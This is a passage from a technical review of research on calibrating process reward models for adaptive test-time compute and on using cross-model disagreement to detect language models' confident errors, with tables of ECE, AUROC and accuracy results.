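attempts, rounded up. For $C = 95\%$, a problem with $p = 0.5$ needs 5 attempts and one with $p = 0.1$ needs 29. If the PRM outputs 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after 5 attempts and has only a 41% chance of a correct one. Park and colleagues call this method instance-adaptive scaling. In their experiments they set $C$ to 99%, used the 10% quantile for $p$, and allowed at most 64 attempts. With these settings, any problem with an estimate below about 7% gets all 64.

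The formula addresses only whether a correct attempt exists. The system still has to find it, and the accuracy guarantee assumes a PRM that can always tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Accuracy in the experiments stayed well below 99%, partly because real PRMs cannot do this and partly because the number of attempts was capped at 64. Even with a perfect PRM and no cap, the proven minimum accuracy at these settings is at best about 89%, because the cautious estimate is still too high about one time in ten. The proof also assumes that new problems resemble those used for calibration, which is doubtful for AIME.

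### What calibration saved

Park and colleagues tested six language models on MATH500, whose 500 problems are similar to the calibration data, and on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table shows its calibration error with each language model.

| ECE of the PRM's scores | MATH500, original | MATH500, calibrated | AIME, original | AIME, calibrated |
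|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The improvement is largest on AIME, but a low error there can partly reflect how hard the problems are. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of them on a single attempt, so a PRM that always gave a score near zero would look almost perfectly calibrated. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally improved less. It fell only from 0.46 to 0.40 with Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, and it rose slightly with two of the six models on MATH500. The Brier score improved in all twelve cases.

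The next table shows what happened when the calibrated PRM set the number of attempts. The original PRM still chose among them.

| Accuracy (share of the 64 attempts used) | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 64 | MATH500, adaptive | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 64 | AIME, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% (64%) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% (36%) | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% (97%) |
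| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% (25%) | 9.3% | 15.0% | 15.2% (94%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% (23%) | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% (91%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% (34%) | 7.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% (97%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% (31%) | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% (96%) |

On MATH500, the adaptive method used 64% fewer attempts on average and lost between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. It used about four times as many attempts on the hardest problems as on the easiest. On AIME it saved almost no attempts, because nearly every problem was hard enough to need the maximum. The accuracy changes on AIME are probably mostly noise, because they are too large to come from such small cuts in attempts, and one problem is worth 1.7 points.

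With the original PRM, the same formula allowed barely more than one attempt per problem, even on AIME, and accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt. The comparison puts the original PRM at a disadvantage, because best-of-N sets the budget before the language model has written anything, and a PRM built to grade written steps has only the question to score. It also has to give all six language models the same budget.

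The savings are relative to a fixed budget of 64 attempts, and a smaller fixed budget might have done nearly as well on MATH500. Park and colleagues reply that a budget that suits easy problems could be far too small for harder ones, and that no single budget was clearly best across difficulty levels.

The reported savings for beam search reach about 75% with accuracy maintained. That figure matches a single result, Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, where the adaptive search used 26% of the fixed budget and solved four of 60 problems instead of two. Averaged over the six models, beam search saved between 35% and 47%, depending on the test set and on whether the system cut the number of partial solutions or the number of continuations of each. The saving for best-of-N on AIME was 4%.

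Some of the accuracy gains from beam search are also partly due to a weak baseline. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70% to 85% with 40% of the compute, but ordinary best-of-64 already reached 82%.

### Estimates at any level of caution

Quantile regression has two weaknesses. Developers must choose the quantiles before training, so a system that has learned the 10%, 50% and 90% levels cannot give a 25% estimate later. The model also learns each level separately, so its 90% estimate can come out below its 50% estimate, even though a true 90% quantile is never lower than the 50% quantile.

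In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) remove both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, this keeps the values in order, matching, for example, the lowest tenth of one distribution to the lowest tenth of the other. They trained a network to learn such a mapping from the PRM's raw scores to observed success rates, using the PRM's internal activations as context. The network's structure forces its output to rise with the quantile level, so estimates cannot cross, and a developer can request any level without retraining. Ma did part of the work as an intern at the Lab.

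Where the PRM already ranked solutions reliably, they report substantially better calibration than with quantile regression on both MATH500 and AIME. Part of the gain may come from their using the mean of the predicted distribution for their own method but the median for quantile regression, because the mean is the better choice for the Brier score, which penalises squared error.

The benefit for setting budgets is less certain. Ma and colleagues report that their method generally gave higher best-of-N accuracy than the uncalibrated PRM, an easy baseline to beat. They show its clearest advantage over quantile regression with R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, where quantile regression's accuracy dropped sharply at quantile levels above 80%. Those levels give optimistic estimates, whereas Park and colleagues set their budgets with the 10% level.

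## Disagreement between models as a sign of confident errors

Self-consistency is how similar a model's answers are when it answers the same question several times. Many methods treat it as a sign of confidence, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. This method fails when a model repeats a wrong answer. If the model gives the same wrong year for an event in all ten samples, its self-consistency is perfect, and more samples are unlikely to reveal the error.

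*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) addresses this failure by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Thost works at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, another author did his share of the work there, and the Lab funded part of the research.

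### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

The method needs only the text of the answers. Let $s(a, b)$ be the similarity in meaning between two answers, where 1 means that they say the same thing. The target model, whose reliability is in question, gives $n$ answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Each of the $m$ models in a comparison group, the ensemble, also gives $n$ answers, and $r^{(i)}_j$ is answer $j$ from model $i$. The three measures are

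$$\text{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

$$\text{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\bigl(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

$$\text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the spread of the target's own answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is doubt about whether the target is the right model to ask. In theory, EU measures how far the target is from an ideal model, and the ensemble stands in for that ideal. Total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of AU and EU.

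Suppose the target model gives the same answer every time, but that answer has an average similarity of only 0.3 to the other models' answers. The target's self-similarity is 1.0, so its aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and a self-consistency check would not flag the answer. Epistemic and total uncertainty are both 0.7.

The formula for epistemic uncertainty subtracts the aleatoric term, so that term cancels when the two are added, leaving total uncertainty equal to the target model's average disagreement with the ensemble. The target's self-consistency still matters indirectly, because scattered answers cannot all match the other models' answers.

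In the main experiments, the target appears to be one of the five models in its own ensemble. Total uncertainty in the example would then be 1 − (1.0 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.56 instead of 0.7. Including the target reduces epistemic uncertainty by a fifth on every question, which gives self-consistency slightly more weight in the total.

### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model was the target in turn. The ten tasks were seven question-answering datasets, grade-school maths (GSM8K), German-to-English translation (WMT16) and news summaries (XSum), with 100 prompts from each.

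Both methods used ten answers per question. Self-consistency took all ten from the target model, and total uncertainty took two from each of the five models. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether the target's first answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. They checked 100 of these judgments by hand and disagreed with fewer than 6%.

The table gives averages over the five targets. The last two columns show accuracy when the system answers only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty.

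| Task | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, total | Accuracy at 80%, self-consistency | Accuracy at 80%, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| WMT16 translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum | 0.60 | 0.71 | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| NQ-open | 0.68 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.75 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
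| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| QASPER | 0.61 | 0.64 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

AUROC rose on every task, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and translation (0.13). On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to guessing.

Two of the three largest gains rest on very few errors. The models were right on 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions and 91% to 97% of the translations, so each model made only three to nine mistakes on each task. In a test of different weightings, the paper also reports translation averages below 0.4 for both methods, which conflicts with its main results. The HotpotQA gain is more reliable because the models got 29% to 42% of those questions wrong. With all tasks and models pooled, AUROC rose only from 0.707 to 0.746.

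The most direct evidence on confident errors is that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference shrank as the target model's answers became more varied. On its own, epistemic uncertainty ranked answers worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks. Subtracting the aleatoric term lowers the score on questions where the model's varied answers show that it is guessing, so the two measures work best together.

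With Mistral as the target, the researchers also compared total uncertainty with more than a dozen other methods on eight tasks. Total uncertainty had the highest average AUROC, 0.72 against 0.64 for the runner-up, but on four tasks at least one other method scored higher. It trailed by the most on GSM8K, where it scored 0.61 and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples from the same model, scored 0.77.

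### Declining to answer

When the system answers 80% of questions, total uncertainty gives higher accuracy than self-consistency on eight of the ten tasks and does slightly worse on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. At 90%, it does better on only four tasks, ties on two and does worse on four, though never by more than 0.7 percentage points.

The benefit is clearer when the error rate is averaged over different shares of questions answered. Total uncertainty lowers this average, called the area under the risk-coverage curve, on all ten tasks. This suggests that the method helps most when a system answers only the questions it rates safest. Self-consistency would include confident errors among those answers.

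Hamidieh and colleagues write that on both HotpotQA and XSum, total uncertainty raised accuracy at 90% coverage by over 1.5 points and cut this area by over 20%. Their figures support this for HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 2.0 points and the area fell by 32%, but not for XSum, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points, from 24.4% to 25.6%, and the area fell by about 11%, from 0.681 to 0.609.

Total uncertainty ranks answers but is not a probability, so a score of 0.56 does not mean a 56% chance of error. The scale also depends on how the software measures similarity. AUROC does not measure calibration, although the paper calls its AUROC results "ranking-based calibration". To set a probability threshold for withholding answers, a developer would first need labelled answers to measure how often answers with a given score are correct.

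In the earlier paper *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, two of whom list the Lab as an affiliation, estimated the probability that an answer is correct using only the model's text output. They reworded and reordered prompts, measured how much the answers changed, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, to 1,000 labelled answers per dataset. The regression's expected calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.06 on four question-answering datasets, where an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference. But all the measurements come from a single model, so a wrong answer that the model repeats under every rewording can still get high confidence.

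### Why one correct answer helps

Models can disagree because some of them are wrong or because a question has several good answers. For example, two accurate summaries of the same article may emphasise different facts, and the method would count the difference as uncertainty. The method works best when correct answers are similar and wrong ones vary.

Epistemic uncertainty detected errors better on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks). It did worse where the models succeeded on different questions, because when one model was right, the others often gave wrong answers. XSum was the extreme case, with low accuracy and many valid summaries for each article.

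The results also depend on how the researchers measured similarity between answers. In the main experiments, they turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. When they instead used a model that judges whether one answer implies another on TriviaQA, the average AUROC of total uncertainty rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

### Errors that models share

If all five models give the same wrong answer, all three uncertainty measures are zero, as they would be for a right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen when models have similar training data or design.

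Different models often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Cross-model checks may therefore become less useful as models improve, even if the models come from several developers.

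Models' errors are also correlated on other kinds of question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between models' errors on rough numerical estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families, so using models from different developers may not solve the problem.

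Shared errors can also make the one model that is right look the least reliable. Suppose four models always give the same wrong answer, the fifth always gives the right one, and the similarity between the two answers is 0.3. If the ensemble includes the target model, total uncertainty is 0.56 for the right model and 0.14 for each of the others. A similar effect may explain why the method did worse than self-consistency for Llama 3.1 on five of the ten tasks. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but its AUROC fell from 0.73 with self-consistency to 0.63 with the method.

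In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on nearly all the questions the vote got wrong, disagreement would still have shown that some model was wrong, but not which one.

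### Whether one model could do the job

Running several models on a single graphics processor takes longer than running one. In the researchers' test, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds, and two from each of five models took 392 seconds, mostly because of the time needed to load each model. With five processors in parallel, the ensemble took about 78 seconds. The ensemble can also work with fewer answers. In a separate test on TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave an average AUROC of 0.89, while 20 answers from the target model alone gave 0.77.

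Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check that takes less computation, in which a second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own. The check treats an answer as more likely to be wrong when the second model gives its words a lower probability. On the MMLU exam questions, average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of similar size from another developer worked as well as a much stronger one. But when Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share or to their nearly equal accuracy.

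In *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), Xue, Lab researcher Greenewald and colleagues studied how much a single model's answers can reveal about its errors. They trained a network on labelled examples to get as much information as possible from the similarities between one model's answers, and existing self-consistency methods performed almost as well. Adding a second model raised the best achievable performance, even when the second model was weaker.

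To limit the cost, they queried the second model only when self-consistency was neither high nor low. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule skips confident errors, where a second model is most useful. Keeping 95% of the improvement in AUROC under this rule also required querying the second model on 72% to 87% of questions.

A possible alternative to comparing several models is to train one to recognise its own errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated in words.

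Whether the models' predictions tracked accuracy or consistency depended on how closely the test questions resembled the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, its predictions correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99). When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medical questions, the predictions again tracked consistency.

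Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones it relies on how strongly it favours one answer. That preference can be equally strong whether the answer is true or false. Even a confidence score trained on correct answers may therefore miss the same errors as self-consistency on unfamiliar subjects. The study covers only small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so it leaves open whether larger or reasoning models can do better.
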